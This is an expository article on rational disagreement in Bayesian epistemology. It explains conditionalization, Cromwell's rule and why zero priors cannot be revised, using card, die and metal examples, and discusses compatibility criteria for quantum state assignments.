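# Rational disagreement between people with different evidence, and why neither may give probability zero to what happens

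## Probability, evidence and the meaning of zero

Rational disagreement is disagreement in which nobody has made a mistake. It most often arises because people have different evidence. Two people may give different probabilities to rain tomorrow, or to a defendant's guilt, because one has seen something the other has not. Philosophers and statisticians study such cases within Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how confident a person should be in a claim and how that confidence should change with new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay contained its main ideas. Under the theory, people can differ a good deal, but zero is a special case, because someone who gives probability zero to something that then happens cannot correct this by the theory's ordinary method of learning from evidence.

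A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they give it, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident they are that it is true. The *outcomes* are the ways things could turn out, exactly one of which occurs. A claim corresponds to the set of outcomes in which it is true, and the credence in the claim is the sum of the credences in those outcomes. The credences in all the outcomes must sum to 1. The outcomes to which a person gives a credence above zero make up that person's *support*.

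One common argument for these rules is about betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She will therefore pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Critics reply that someone who loathes betting may be very confident of a claim and still refuse the bet. Some philosophers instead defend the rules by arguing that credences that break them are needlessly inaccurate.

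### One card, two credences

Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack of 52 and puts it face down on the table. Tom sees nothing of its face, and Ruth sees only a flash of red. Both know that the pack is complete and the shuffle fair, so before the draw each gave every card a probability of 1/52.

Tom has learned nothing that bears on which card it is, and his credence in the ace of hearts stays at 1/52. Ruth has learned that the card is red. The standard rule for learning a piece of evidence E is *conditionalization*: drop the outcomes in which E is false and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Ruth drops the 26 black cards. The red ones hold half of her credence between them, so she doubles each, and the ace of hearts goes from 1/52 to 1/26. In symbols, for any claim H and any evidence E with P(E) above zero,

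P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

where P(H|E) stands for the probability of H given E. The common rescaling factor has a reason behind it. Redness is as true of the three of diamonds as of the ace of hearts, so the glimpse gives Ruth no ground for favouring either over the other, and if she thought them equally likely before she should think so still.

Ruth's probabilities before the glimpse are her *prior*, and those after it are her *posterior*. The labels are relative to a particular piece of evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior." Ruth's posterior after the glimpse is therefore her prior for the next piece of evidence she receives.

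E has to be everything the person has learned, including how they came to learn it. *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley, 1980) gives a legal example. Forensic evidence shows that a criminal has some property, and the police later learn that a man named Smith has it. An officer who heard the description may have remembered Smith, or the police may have searched their files until they found somebody who fitted. The probability of Smith's guilt depends on which of these happened, even though the fact about him is the same.

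Tom and Ruth are both right about the card, given the evidence each has. In 5,200 such draws, with Ruth glimpsing the colour every time, the ace of hearts would come up about 100 times, or once in 52 draws, as Tom expects. All of these would fall among the roughly 2,600 draws in which Ruth sees red, so she is right to expect the ace in one of every 26 of those.

A bookmaker could still profit from the pair. Tom would consider £1 a fair price for selling a promise to pay £52 if the card is the ace of hearts, and Ruth would consider £2 a fair price for buying it. The bookmaker buys from Tom, sells to Ruth and keeps £1 whatever the card is. Tom and Ruth are certain to lose £1 between them, but neither is certain to lose money individually, so the Dutch book argument does not show that either is irrational.

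Both credences also come from a single probability distribution, the one that gives each card 1/52. Conditionalizing it on each person's evidence yields that person's credences. Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*, call such a distribution an *ur-prior*; it is also called a *common prior*. If Ruth tells Tom what she saw and he believes her, his credence becomes 1/26 and they no longer disagree.

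Lindley thought that differing information explains at least part of the difference between two scientists' probabilities, but that two scientists with the same information might still reasonably differ. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of coherence. Objective Bayesians want further constraints, such as spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This dispute doesn't affect the card example, because a fair shuffle gives everyone the same prior.

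### The odds form

For a single claim it is often easier to work with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Since P(H and E) equals P(H) × P(E|H), one can write out the formula for H and again for not-H and divide. P(E) cancels, which leaves

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)].

The last factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The card is certain to be red if it is the ace of hearts and has a 25/51 chance of being red if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 51/25, a little over 2. Multiplying Ruth's prior odds of 1 to 51 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 25, which is a probability of 1/26 again.

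The odds form shows how fast evidence can overturn a low prior. Suppose a stranger's coin keeps landing heads. An onlooker begins by giving it one chance in a million of having two heads, and otherwise takes it to be fair. Each head is twice as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so each head doubles the odds that the coin has two heads. Twenty heads in a row multiply those odds by 1,048,576, which makes them slightly better than even. Ten more take them past 1,000 to 1.

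### Why a zero never rises

Now let a second onlooker begin with exactly zero for the two-headed coin. Every outcome in which H and E are both true is an outcome in which H is true, so P(H and E) cannot exceed P(H). If P(H) = 0, then P(H and E) = 0 as well, and for every E of positive probability

P(H|E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

No amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains this using odds. Prior odds of 0 to 1, multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio, are still 0 to 1. The same reasoning applied to not-H shows that a probability of 1 can never fall. After thirty heads, or three thousand, the second onlooker still believes the coin is fair and gives the next toss a probability of 1/2 of landing heads.

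The proof requires E to have positive probability. Suppose a man gives probability zero to a card being the ace of hearts, then turns it over and finds that it is. Applying the formula would mean dividing by zero, so conditionalization gives him no posterior. What he should do instead is a separate problem with several rival answers.

### The guarantee for the actual outcome

There is a more cheerful theorem to set beside this one. Let w be the actual outcome, the one that in fact occurs, and suppose that a person's prior gives it P(w) > 0. Suppose also that the evidence E is true. Then w is one of the outcomes in which E is true, so "w and E" is simply w, and P(E) is at least P(w) and therefore positive. Conditionalization applies, and

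P(w|E) = P(w) / P(E).

Since P(E) is at most 1, the posterior probability of w is at least as great as its prior. The same holds for each further piece of true evidence. If the card is the ace of hearts, a person who learns that it is red, then that it is a heart, then that it is an ace raises the probability of that card from 1/52 to 1/26, 1/13 and finally 1. Someone who starts by giving every possibility a probability above zero and learns only truths therefore never gives probability zero to what happens.

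The guarantee does not identify the actual outcome, because every outcome that survives the evidence rises by the same factor. It also applies only to single outcomes. A true claim that covers many outcomes can lose most of its probability to true evidence. Suppose again that the card is the ace of hearts, and consider the claim that it is either black or an ace. The claim is true, and it starts with probability 28/52, just over one half. When Ruth sees red, only the two red aces still satisfy the claim, and its probability drops to 1/13. It cannot drop to zero, because the actual outcome, w, is one of the outcomes it covers.

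### Earned zeros and prior zeros

Conditionalization itself produces zeros. After her glimpse, Ruth gives probability zero to every black card, including the ace of spades. Those zeros are justified because she gave each black card a positive probability until true evidence ruled them all out. A third player, Walter, saw nothing and gave zero to the ace of hearts before the draw because he has a feeling that it never comes up. Although the two assign the same number, Ruth cannot have given zero to the actual card if it really was red, while Walter may have, because no evidence ruled out the ace of hearts.

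If the red that Ruth saw was the reflection of a lamp, and the card is the ace of spades, then she has conditionalized correctly and still gives zero to the actual outcome. Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2002), in *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments*, discuss a zero of this sort, which rests on a mistaken observation from across a room. A second look removes it. Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin, in *How much state assignments can differ*, start instead from knowledge, reasoning that nobody can obtain a result that anybody knows to be impossible. They exclude guesses and badly designed measurements from this principle, and they grant that one could argue that nobody ever knows any result to be strictly impossible. A zero that comes from knowledge is harmless by definition, but a person may not be able to tell whether their zero came from knowledge.

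This is also why "never give probability zero to what occurs" is poor advice as it stands. It is a good standard for judging credences afterwards, but a person choosing credences does not yet know which outcome will occur. Walter may meet the standard by accident, if the card turns out to be the seven of clubs. Caves and colleagues make a related objection to Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin's argument, which appeals to a real state of affairs. Caves and colleagues prefer conditions that refer only to what people believe.

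A person can follow the advice indirectly, by giving every outcome a positive probability at the start and being careful about what to accept as evidence. Fifty-one of the fifty-two cards will not be the card on the table, but a person has to give all fifty-two a positive probability to be sure of giving one to the right card.

### Cromwell's rule

Lindley named the first half of that policy. In 1980 he proposed adding a requirement to the usual rules of probability that, when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero. He suggested calling it *Cromwell's rule*, after advice Oliver Cromwell gave the Church of Scotland in a letter of 1650. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, Cromwell was camped outside Edinburgh and trying to persuade the church to drop its support for Charles II, and he asked its members to think it possible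 that they might be mistaken.

Lindley's best-known illustration is in his book *Making Decisions*. In a passage reproduced in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, he tells the reader to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". He says one in a million is enough, but a person who leaves none will be unmoved even when an army of astronauts returns with samples of the cheese. The coin example supports his choice of number, since twenty heads were enough to raise a probability of one in a million to an even chance. A prior of one in 10³⁰ would need about a hundred heads.

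The rule does not seem to follow from coherence alone. Despite his zero, Walter's credences sum to 1, he conditionalizes as he should, and nobody can make a Dutch book against him. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on induction, presents the rule as a consequence of coherent updating, which seems too strong. Lindley saw nothing in the usual Bayesian axioms to exclude such a zero, but he thought it unreasonably rigid, so he wanted an extra axiom to rule it out.

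The extra axiom has to allow zeros like Ruth's. Lindley's 2000 version does so by letting the probability of A given B be 1 only if A follows logically from B. A red card cannot be the ace of spades, so Ruth complies, but Walter does not. Philosophers call the requirement that every possible outcome get a probability above zero *regularity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that imposing regularity after evidence as well as before conflicts with conditionalization, because learning E reduces the probability of not-E to zero. The axiom also allows probabilities of 0 and 1 in matters of logic and arithmetic. Most people would give probability 0.1 to the millionth digit of pi being 7, but a long and accurate calculation entitles them to move to 0 or 1.

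Zero probabilities like Walter's are easy to spot in a pack of cards, but in practice they tend to come from simplifying assumptions. Lindley describes a scientist who is certain that a string of zeros and ones comes from independent tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, this scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. A colleague who leaves the coin's bias open will learn from the hundred zeros, but will go on expecting an even chance when the digits strictly alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. A third lets each digit depend on the one before it, and so can learn the alternation, but fails on a string that repeats 0, 1, 1. Each has in effect ruled out in advance something that the next allows for.

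The first scientist would not suspect a problem beforehand either. Lindley cites a theorem of Philip Dawid's that every Bayesian is certain, by their own probabilities, of being calibrated, meaning that events they give probability p turn out true a fraction p of the time. The believer in the fair coin is almost sure that a hundred zeros will not occur. Lindley advised using the simple model but keeping its probability slightly below 1, so that surprising data can count against it.

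The rule against giving any possible outcome probability zero is easy to follow when there are finitely many outcomes. For example, each of the 52 cards in a deck can have probability 1/52. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can follow the rule, or should try to, when the outcomes are all the possible results of an endless series of coin tosses.

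## Two people who see different faces of a die

Ruth knew everything Tom knew about the card, and one thing more. More often, each person has seen something the other has missed. Caves and colleagues give an example with a die on a table. Alice sees only its north face, which shows 4, and Bob sees only its east face, which shows 1. Neither can see the top.

Opposite faces of a die add up to 7. A 4 on the north face means a 3 on the south face, so Alice knows that the top is neither 3 nor 4. Bob's 1 on the east face means a 6 on the west face, so he knows that the top is neither 1 nor 6. Before looking, each gave every number a probability of 1/6. With a 1, 2, 5 or 6 on top, the 4 is equally likely to face north, so Alice has no reason to favour any of the four numbers she has left. The same goes for Bob. Conditionalization gives them these credences:

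| Number on top | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Alice | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bob | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Alice gives a one in four chance that the 6 is on top, and Bob is certain that it isn't. Both are rational, because if somebody threw the die thousands of times, a 6 would be on top in about a quarter of the throws in which Alice saw a 4, and in none of the throws in which Bob saw a 1. Whenever Alice saw a 4 and a 6 was on top, Bob would have seen a number other than 1.

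Once they share their evidence, both will conclude that the top is 2 or 5. Caves and colleagues call people's beliefs *concordant* when they give probability zero to the same outcomes. They add that people who have shared their evidence may still assign different probabilities to the remaining outcomes.

Alice and Bob can work out the top face exactly if they also know which of the two mirror-image forms of dice they are looking at. On most Western dice, the 1, 2 and 3 run anticlockwise round the corner where they meet. If such a die has a 4 to the north and a 1 to the east, it has a 2 on top. Nobody could work this out from Alice's and Bob's credences alone, because each of them gave 2 and 5 the same probability.

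### A mistaken report from the south side

Charlie now says from across the room that the south face shows 5. That would put a 2 on the north face, so Charlie rules out 2 and 5 for the top and gives a quarter each to 1, 3, 4 and 6. Alice gives probability zero to 3 and 4, Bob to 1 and 6, and Charlie to 2 and 5, so whatever number is on top, one of them has ruled it out.

The three cannot agree until somebody gives up a belief they were certain of, and we cannot tell from their credences who is mistaken. Charlie may look again and find a 3 on the south face. But if somebody threw the die again after Alice and Bob looked, Alice and Bob should give up their beliefs instead.

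Alice and Charlie contradict each other even without Bob, since a die with a 4 on its north face has a 3 on its south face, not a 5. Their credences about the top face don't reveal this, because both leave 1 and 6 open. The conflict appears only if one asks about the whole die's orientation or brings in Bob. Two people's credences on one question can therefore be compatible even when their evidence cannot all be true.

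### The overlap test

People's credences about the same thing can come from different true evidence only if their supports overlap, meaning that everyone gives at least one shared outcome a probability above zero. Such credences are *compatible*. Alice's and Bob's credences are compatible because both leave 2 and 5 open. Adding Charlie's makes the three sets incompatible, because no outcome is left open by all of them.

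If the guarantee for the actual outcome applies to both Alice and Bob, that outcome lies in both of their supports, so the condition holds. This is true even if they started from different priors.

Leifer and Spekkens (2011), in *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states*, prove the same thing without mentioning the actual outcome. Suppose Y is the number on top, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the two people's credences about it. Leifer and Spekkens call Q₁ and Q₂ compatible if there is a joint probability distribution P over Y and two pieces of evidence, x₁ and x₂, such that conditionalizing on x₁ gives Q₁ and conditionalizing on x₂ gives Q₂. P(x₁ and x₂) must also be above zero, so that the two pieces of evidence could turn up together.

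Suppose there is such a distribution. Someone with both pieces of evidence could then conditionalize on both. Conditionalization never raises a probability of zero, so Alice and Bob each give positive probability to any outcome that this person does. This person's credences sum to 1, so there is at least one such outcome, and it lies in both supports.

The converse also holds. If the supports of Q₁ and Q₂ overlap, one can always describe a situation in which two rational people arrive at exactly those credences. Assume finitely many outcomes, and choose any prior P that gives a positive probability to every outcome that either person leaves open. Put a lamp in front of Alice, and let the chance that it lights when the outcome is y be

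P(Alice's lamp | y) = c₁ × Q₁(y) / P(y),

where c₁ is a positive number small enough to keep this from exceeding 1. Give Bob a lamp that works in the same way, with Q₂ and c₂. Make the lamps *conditionally independent*: once the outcome is fixed, whether one lights makes no difference to the chance that the other does.

When Alice's lamp lights, she multiplies her prior for each outcome by the chance of the lamp given that outcome. P(y) cancels and leaves c₁ × Q₁(y). These products add up to c₁, and dividing by that total leaves Q₁(y), which is the credence she was supposed to reach. Bob reaches Q₂ by the same steps. The chance that both lamps light is

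c₁ × c₂ × (the sum over all outcomes y of Q₁(y) × Q₂(y) / P(y)).

A term in this sum is positive exactly when y lies in both supports, so the sum is zero if the supports do not overlap. If they do overlap, both lamps can light on the same occasion, and both people are then rational.

Leifer and Spekkens build their situation differently. They pick a distribution Q₀ confined to the overlap and treat each person's credences as a mixture of Q₀ and something else:

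Q₁ = p₁Q₀ + (1 − p₁)Q₁′ and Q₂ = p₂Q₀ + (1 − p₂)Q₂′.

Alice and Bob each receive a signal that is either 0 or 1. The outcome is drawn from Q₀ when both get 0, from Q₁′ when only Alice does, and from Q₂′ when only Bob does. The chances are set so that Alice, on seeing a 0, assigns probability p₁ to Bob having one too, which makes her credences Q₁. Both get 0 with probability p₁ × p₂, which is positive. The same credences pass under both constructions. The lamp construction works with any prior that leaves enough open. In Leifer and Spekkens's construction, the prior is a by-product, but they can choose what somebody who saw both signals would conclude.

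Neither construction recovers what really happened. If one applies the lamps to the die, someone who sees both lit gives 2 and 5 equal probability, while someone who sees both faces of a real Western die knows that the top is 2.

Leifer and Spekkens also warn that some ways of getting evidence cannot produce every compatible pair of credences. If all Bob knows about the die is what Alice has truthfully told him about her own observation, he can rule out only numbers that she has also ruled out, so her support must lie inside his. The credences in the table could not have arisen this way, because each person leaves open two numbers that the other excludes.

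All this assumes that a person who gives an outcome probability zero has ruled it out. Ordinary coherence does not guarantee this, and Caves and colleagues rely on a stronger betting condition, which creates problems when a coin is tossed infinitely many times.

### When there is no common prior

Both constructions assume that the two people started from the same distribution. Subjective Bayesians do not expect this, since two people may simply have differed from the start. Leifer and Spekkens therefore give a second definition, based on whether the two could come to agree. Under this definition, their credences are compatible if there is an experiment whose likelihoods they both accept, and at least one possible result would leave them with identical credences.

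The same requirement applies here. The two people can come to agree if and only if there is at least one outcome to which both give positive probability. If there is, they can check whether it is the actual outcome, and a "yes" makes both of them certain of it. Conversely, conditionalization never raises an outcome's probability from zero, so if their credences become identical, any outcome that still has positive probability must have had it for both people from the beginning.

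Alice and Bob could ask somebody to check whether the top face is a 2. A "yes" would end their disagreement, but a "no" would not. On this reading, if two people pass the test, it may be worth collecting more evidence. If they fail, no amount of evidence will bring them to agree by conditionalization, and one of them has to revise their beliefs in a more drastic way.

Silva, Rizzuti and Duarte (2026), in *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox*, stress how much agreement the test assumes. If the two people share a prior, they must both accept in advance that their two pieces of evidence could occur together. If their priors differ, they must at least accept the same likelihoods for the experiment meant to settle the matter.

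### How little the test excludes

Suppose that Alice gives a claim probability 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. They disagree strongly, but neither rules out either possibility, so neither gives probability zero to what happens. They could have reached these probabilities by starting at even odds and each reading a separate instrument that is right nine times in ten. Alice's instrument indicates that the claim is true, and Bob's indicates that it is false. If the instruments err independently, this pair of readings occurs 9 per cent of the time. Someone who saw both readings would return to even odds.

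Knowing that one person gives a claim probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.1 does not settle what probability they would give it if they shared their evidence. Suppose there are 100 equally likely cases. Alice's evidence turns up in 10 of them, and the claim is true in 9 of those 10, so she should give it 0.9. Bob's evidence turns up in 90 cases, and the claim is true only in the same 9, so he should give it 0.1. Both pieces of evidence turn up together only in those 9 cases, so someone who had both would be certain that the claim is true. Swapping true and false throughout gives an example in which the combined evidence proves the claim false.

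Duarte (2019), in *Effective state as compatibility between agents*, notes that somebody who spreads their credence evenly is compatible with everyone. If Alice is certain that a coin shows heads, Bob is compatible with her as long as he gives heads any positive probability, even one in a billion.

For this reason, Brun, Hsieh and Perry (2018) complain in *Compatibility of state assignments and pooling of information* that the test is all-or-nothing. It shows whether two assignments could have come from different information about the same thing, but not how likely it is that they did. They study a graded measure suggested by the physicist Alexei Kitaev. For ordinary probabilities, this means taking the smaller of the two credences in each outcome and adding these up. Identical credences score 1 and incompatible ones score 0. Alice and Bob score 1/2 on the die, and the pair at 0.9 and 0.1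 scores 0.2. They do not treat the score as a probability without further assumptions about how the two people got their information, and the 100 cases above support this caution.

People can also pass the test when one of them is wrong, because the test compares their credences only with each other, not with the die. Suppose the north face shows 5, Alice misread it as 4, and the die has a 4 on top. Alice has ruled out the actual number, but Bob, who read the east face correctly, has not. Their credences are still those in the table and still overlap at 2 and 5, but 4 is outside the overlap.

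### Quantum states and Peierls's two conditions

Much of this discussion comes from quantum physics, where physicists asked how much two people's descriptions of the same system can differ. A *quantum state* gives the probability of every result of every possible measurement of a system. Physicists write it as a *density matrix*, a square table of numbers used to calculate these probabilities. If the density matrix represents what somebody knows, two people with different knowledge should use different density matrices.

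The spin of an electron is a simple case. Measuring it along any direction gives either "up" or "down". A person who knows as much about the spin as quantum theory allows can predict the result along one direction with certainty. This state of maximal knowledge is a *pure state*, and one can picture it as a line through the centre of an abstract plane. The chance of finding an electron prepared in one pure state to be in another is the squared cosine of the angle between their lines. The lines for vertical up and vertical down are at right angles, so an electron prepared in one has no chance of being found in the other. The line for up along a horizontal direction is at 45 degrees to both, so an electron prepared in that state has a 1/2 chance of being found vertically up and a 1/2 chance of being found vertically down.

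Someone who knows less uses a weighted mixture of pure states. The support of a mixture is everything spanned by the lines of its pure states. The support of a single pure state is just its line, while the support of a mixture of two different pure states is the whole plane. Any result at right angles to the support has probability zero.

Mermin (2001), in *Whose Knowledge?*, traces the question to an exchange between the physicists John Bell and Rudolf Peierls. Bell had objected to talk of information in the foundations of quantum theory by asking whose information it was. Peierls replied that different people may use different density matrices, provided that the matrices commute (multiplying them in either order gives the same answer) and their product is not zero.

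Peierls based the requirement that the matrices commute on the uncertainty principle. He reasoned that if one person knows an electron's vertical spin, nobody else can know its horizontal spin, because measuring the horizontal spin would have destroyed the first person's knowledge. Matrices that commute are also easy to interpret, because both people's states reduce to ordinary probabilities over the results of a single measurement, much as with the die.

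The condition is too strict, and Brun and colleagues give a counterexample. Bob knows that somebody prepared a system in one of two pure states whose lines are neither the same nor at right angles. Alice has learned which of the two it was. Bob uses a mixture and Alice uses one of its components. Their matrices do not commute, but both descriptions are sound, since Alice merely knows more than Bob, as Ruth knew more than Tom.

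Mermin works through an earlier counterexample by the physicist Christopher Fuchs, in which nobody touches the system being described. Alice and Bob both know how a pair of linked particles was prepared. For one choice of preparation, Bob therefore gives the near particle probability 3/4 of being up and 1/4 of being down. The particles then separate, and Alice secretly makes a suitable measurement on the far one. Because of the link, she can now assign the near particle a pure state, whose line lies 30 degrees to one side or the other of the "up" line, depending on her result. Bob has heard nothing and rightly keeps his mixture, so his matrix does not commute with hers.

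Mermin also explains where Peierls's reasoning fails. Alice's result limits what anybody else can know about the near particle, but Bob does not know what she found, or even whether she measured anything, so he does not know what those limits are.

The other condition, that the product of the two density matrices is not zero, still holds. Mermin proved that the product is zero exactly when some measurement has a result to which one person gives probability 1 and the other gives probability 0. The condition therefore rules out only this kind of contradiction. Mermin left open whether people's states had to meet any further condition.

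### Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin's argument

Brun and colleagues arrived at the same overlap test. Density matrices can represent what different people know about one system if and only if all their supports share at least one pure state.

The proof that the condition is necessary uses three assumptions. The first is the principle that nobody can obtain a result that somebody knows to be impossible. The second is that if nobody can find a system in either of two pure states, nobody can find it in any *superposition* of them, meaning any other line in the plane that the two lines span. The third is that somebody can find the system in some state. The lines that Alice excludes and those that Bob excludes, together with everything these lines span, cannot fill the whole space, since something must remain possible. So at least one line is at right angles to all of them, and that line lies in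 both supports.

The step about superpositions, which has no counterpart for the die, makes the quantum test strict for pure states. Suppose Alice is certain the electron is up along the vertical and Bob is certain it is up along a horizontal direction. Alice excludes vertical down, and Bob excludes horizontal down. These are two different lines in a plane, so together they span it, which leaves no possible state for the electron. The same is true of any two different pure states of any system, because two different lines meet only at the centre. Two people with maximal knowledge must therefore assign the same state.

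This pair satisfies Peierls's condition about the product. Alice and Bob each give probability 1/2 to the result the other is certain of, and no measurement is sure to prove one of them wrong. This is why Silva and colleagues warn against confusing the two requirements. But when at least one of two people uses a true mixture for an electron's spin, they always pass, because that person's support is the whole plane.

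For the converse, Brun and colleagues describe how two states whose supports share a pure state could arise. They add two auxiliary systems, one for Alice and one for Bob. Alice and Bob both know how the three systems were prepared together. Each measures only their own auxiliary system, and nobody touches the system they are interested in. The preparation allows both to get the result 0. If they do, Alice, knowing only her own result, assigns exactly the density matrix she was supposed to have, and Bob likewise assigns his. Anybody who heard both results would assign the shared pure state. This construction works for systems with finitely many dimensions and is close to Leifer and Spekkens's construction with two signals.

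In a short account of the result, Brun and colleagues assume that everyone's information is *accurate* and *reliable*. Information is accurate if people have carried out and recorded their measurements correctly and nobody has lied to them. It is reliable if no disturbance that they are unaware of has since made it wrong. If Charlie misreads the south face, his information is inaccurate. If somebody throws the die again without Alice knowing, her information is no longer reliable, even though it was accurate. Looking at a die does not turn it over, so information easily stays reliable in ordinary cases, but measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it, and Bob may make Alice's information unreliable just by acquiring his own.

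Brun and colleagues grant that one could argue nobody ever knows a result to be strictly impossible. In that case, every realistic support is the whole space and any collection of states passes the test, although the chance of arriving at some of them might be tiny.

Silva and colleagues apply the test to a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle and sees a result, while Wigner, outside, assigns a single pure state to the particle and the friend's record of it. For one measurement on the whole laboratory, Wigner is certain of a particular result, and the friend gives that result probability 1/2. The supports of their probability distributions overlap, so Silva and colleagues conclude that there is no paradox. But when they turn to the quantum states, they describe the friend by an even mixture of the two results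 she might have seen. A friend who has seen her result would use a pure state different from Wigner's, and two different pure states fail the test, so the puzzle seems to remain for her.

### Whether the test needs a fact of the matter

Brun and colleagues assume that each person has part of a valid body of information, all of which a single observer could have. Caves and colleagues derive the same criterion without assuming such an observer. They call the belief that a result is impossible a *firm belief*, and they ask whether any density matrix is consistent with everyone's firm beliefs. One exists exactly when the supports of everyone's density matrices share a pure state. People who meet this criterion can adopt each other's firm beliefs without giving up any of their own. If they don't meet it, somebody must give up a firm belief before they can agree, but this doesn't establish that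 anybody was misinformed.

Leifer and Spekkens are not satisfied with either derivation, because both start from a list of reasonable-sounding requirements. They think a criterion of this kind should follow from the rule people use to update their beliefs. They prove the overlap condition from a quantum version of conditionalization twice, once for people with a common prior and once for people who may come to agree only later.

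The two readings answer different questions, and it is a little surprising that one condition answers both. The first question is whether two sets of credences could both rest on true evidence, which assumes that there is something for the evidence to be true of. The second is whether two people could reach agreement without abandoning a certainty, which concerns only the people themselves.

The difference matters when two people assign incompatible pure states. Caves, Fuchs and Schack later wrote that two people with sufficiently different priors might legitimately assign different pure states to one system. Mohrhoff (2018), in *Objective probability and quantum fuzziness*, replies that by their own earlier result, every density matrix then contradicts something one of the two people firmly believes. This is correct, but it shows only that the two people conflict. Caves, Fuchs and Schack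 could accept that and still deny that either person has broken a rule, since they do not think any rule fixes a person's prior.

Caves and colleagues also doubt that overlap is the only reasonable standard. The only relevant measurement of a die is to look at the top, but a quantum system allows many measurements, and a standard for compatibility can require less than a shared pure state. Their weakest criterion requires only that some measurement have a result that everyone thinks possible. Any finite set of states meets it. If Alice is certain that an electron is up along the vertical and Bob is certain that it is down, they can measure it along a horizontal direction. Both give each result probability 1/2, and afterwards they will assign the same state. In this sense, Caves and colleagues say, overlapping supports are neither sufficient nor necessary for compatibility.

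Leifer and Spekkens answer with the example of a coin that somebody has tossed and hidden. One person is sure that it landed heads, and another is sure that it landed tails. If somebody tosses it again and shows them the result, they will agree about how the coin now lies, but they will have settled nothing about the first toss. The horizontal measurement changes the electron's state in much the same way. This seems a good reply if the dispute is about how the electron was before the measurement. But if Alice and Bob only want to agree on what to expect from the electron next, the measurement lets them do that.

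*QBism, Where Next?* (2023) rejects every requirement of this kind. QBism is an interpretation of quantum theory in which a quantum state is one person's own judgement about what they will experience, and its supporters see no reason why two people's judgements must fit together. The paper gives an example to show that compatibility was never a stable notion. Two people describe a pair of particles. Each puts half the weight on the same pure state, in which a measurement of the first particle is sure to give 0. They put the other half on different states, in which the result may also be 1. They pass the test, then measure the first particle and get 1, to which each had given a probability of one quarter. This rules out the state they shared, and each is now certain of a result for the second particle to which the other gives probability zero.

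Something similar can happen with the die. Suppose somebody looks at the top and truthfully tells Alice and Bob that it is neither 2 nor 5. Alice is left with 1 and 6, and Bob with 3 and 4. But a die with a 4 to the north and a 1 to the east must have 2 or 5 on top, so one of them has misread a face or somebody has moved the die. In the quantum example, anybody who trusted both people would have settled on the one pure state that their supports share and been certain of a 0. On Brun and colleagues' view, the 1 therefore means that at least one of the two was relying on bad information all along. A QBist would reject this conclusion, because in QBism neither person was right or wrong, before or after the measurement, as long as each was coherent.

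## Several people who have ruled out different metals

The lamps that reproduced Alice's and Bob's credences can account for any two sets of credences that overlap, because nothing limits how a person's evidence depends on the outcome. To tell whether a group's disagreement comes from evidence alone, we need to know what kind of evidence its members have. Biesel and colleagues consider the simplest kind, which only rules out some outcomes. Conditionalizing on it leaves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining outcomes unchanged, as when Ruth saw red and every red card doubled in probability.

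Their example, which simplifies the metallurgy, is a piece of metal that is gold, platinum, aluminium, bismuth, silver, iron or copper. Grace has found that it is grey, which leaves platinum, aluminium, silver and iron. Tara has noticed that it tarnishes, which leaves bismuth, silver, iron and copper. Petra knows that it is precious, which leaves gold, platinum, bismuth and silver.

| | Gold | Platinum | Aluminium | Bismuth | Silver | Iron | Copper |
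|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | 1/27 | 2/27 | 4/27 | 3/27 | 4/27 | 6/27 | 7/27 |
| Grace | 0 | 1/8 | 2/8 | 0 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Tara | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/20 | 4/20 | 6/20 | 7/20 |
| Petra | 1/10 | 2/10 | 0 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 0 | 0 |

Each person's credences follow from the common prior. Grace rules out gold, bismuth and copper. Her four remaining metals have prior probabilities of 2/27, 4/27, 4/27 and 6/27, which add up to 16/27. Dividing each by that total gives 2/16, 4/16, 4/16 and 6/16, the numbers in her row. Tara's four metals add up to 20/27 and Petra's to 10/27, and dividing by those totals gives their rows.

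Grace gives iron a probability of 3/8, Tara gives it 3/10 and Petra gives it zero, but the three differ only in what they have ruled out. If they share their evidence, silver is the only metal left, and all three become certain of it.

### Comparing people two at a time

One can check whether people share a common prior without knowing what it is. Neither Grace nor Tara has ruled out silver or iron. Grace's credences in these are 2/8 and 3/8, and Tara's are 4/20 and 6/20. Both pairs are in the ratio 2 to 3, so if either woman learned that the metal was one of these two, she would give silver 2/5 and iron 3/5. Likewise, Grace and Petra both consider silver twice as probable as platinum, and Tara and Petra both have credences in bismuth and silver in the ratio 3 to 4.

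Biesel and colleagues call people *pairwise compatible* when any two of them have the same conditional probabilities over the outcomes neither has ruled out. People who start with a common prior and update by conditionalization are always pairwise compatible, because conditionalization preserves the ratios between the prior probabilities of the remaining outcomes.

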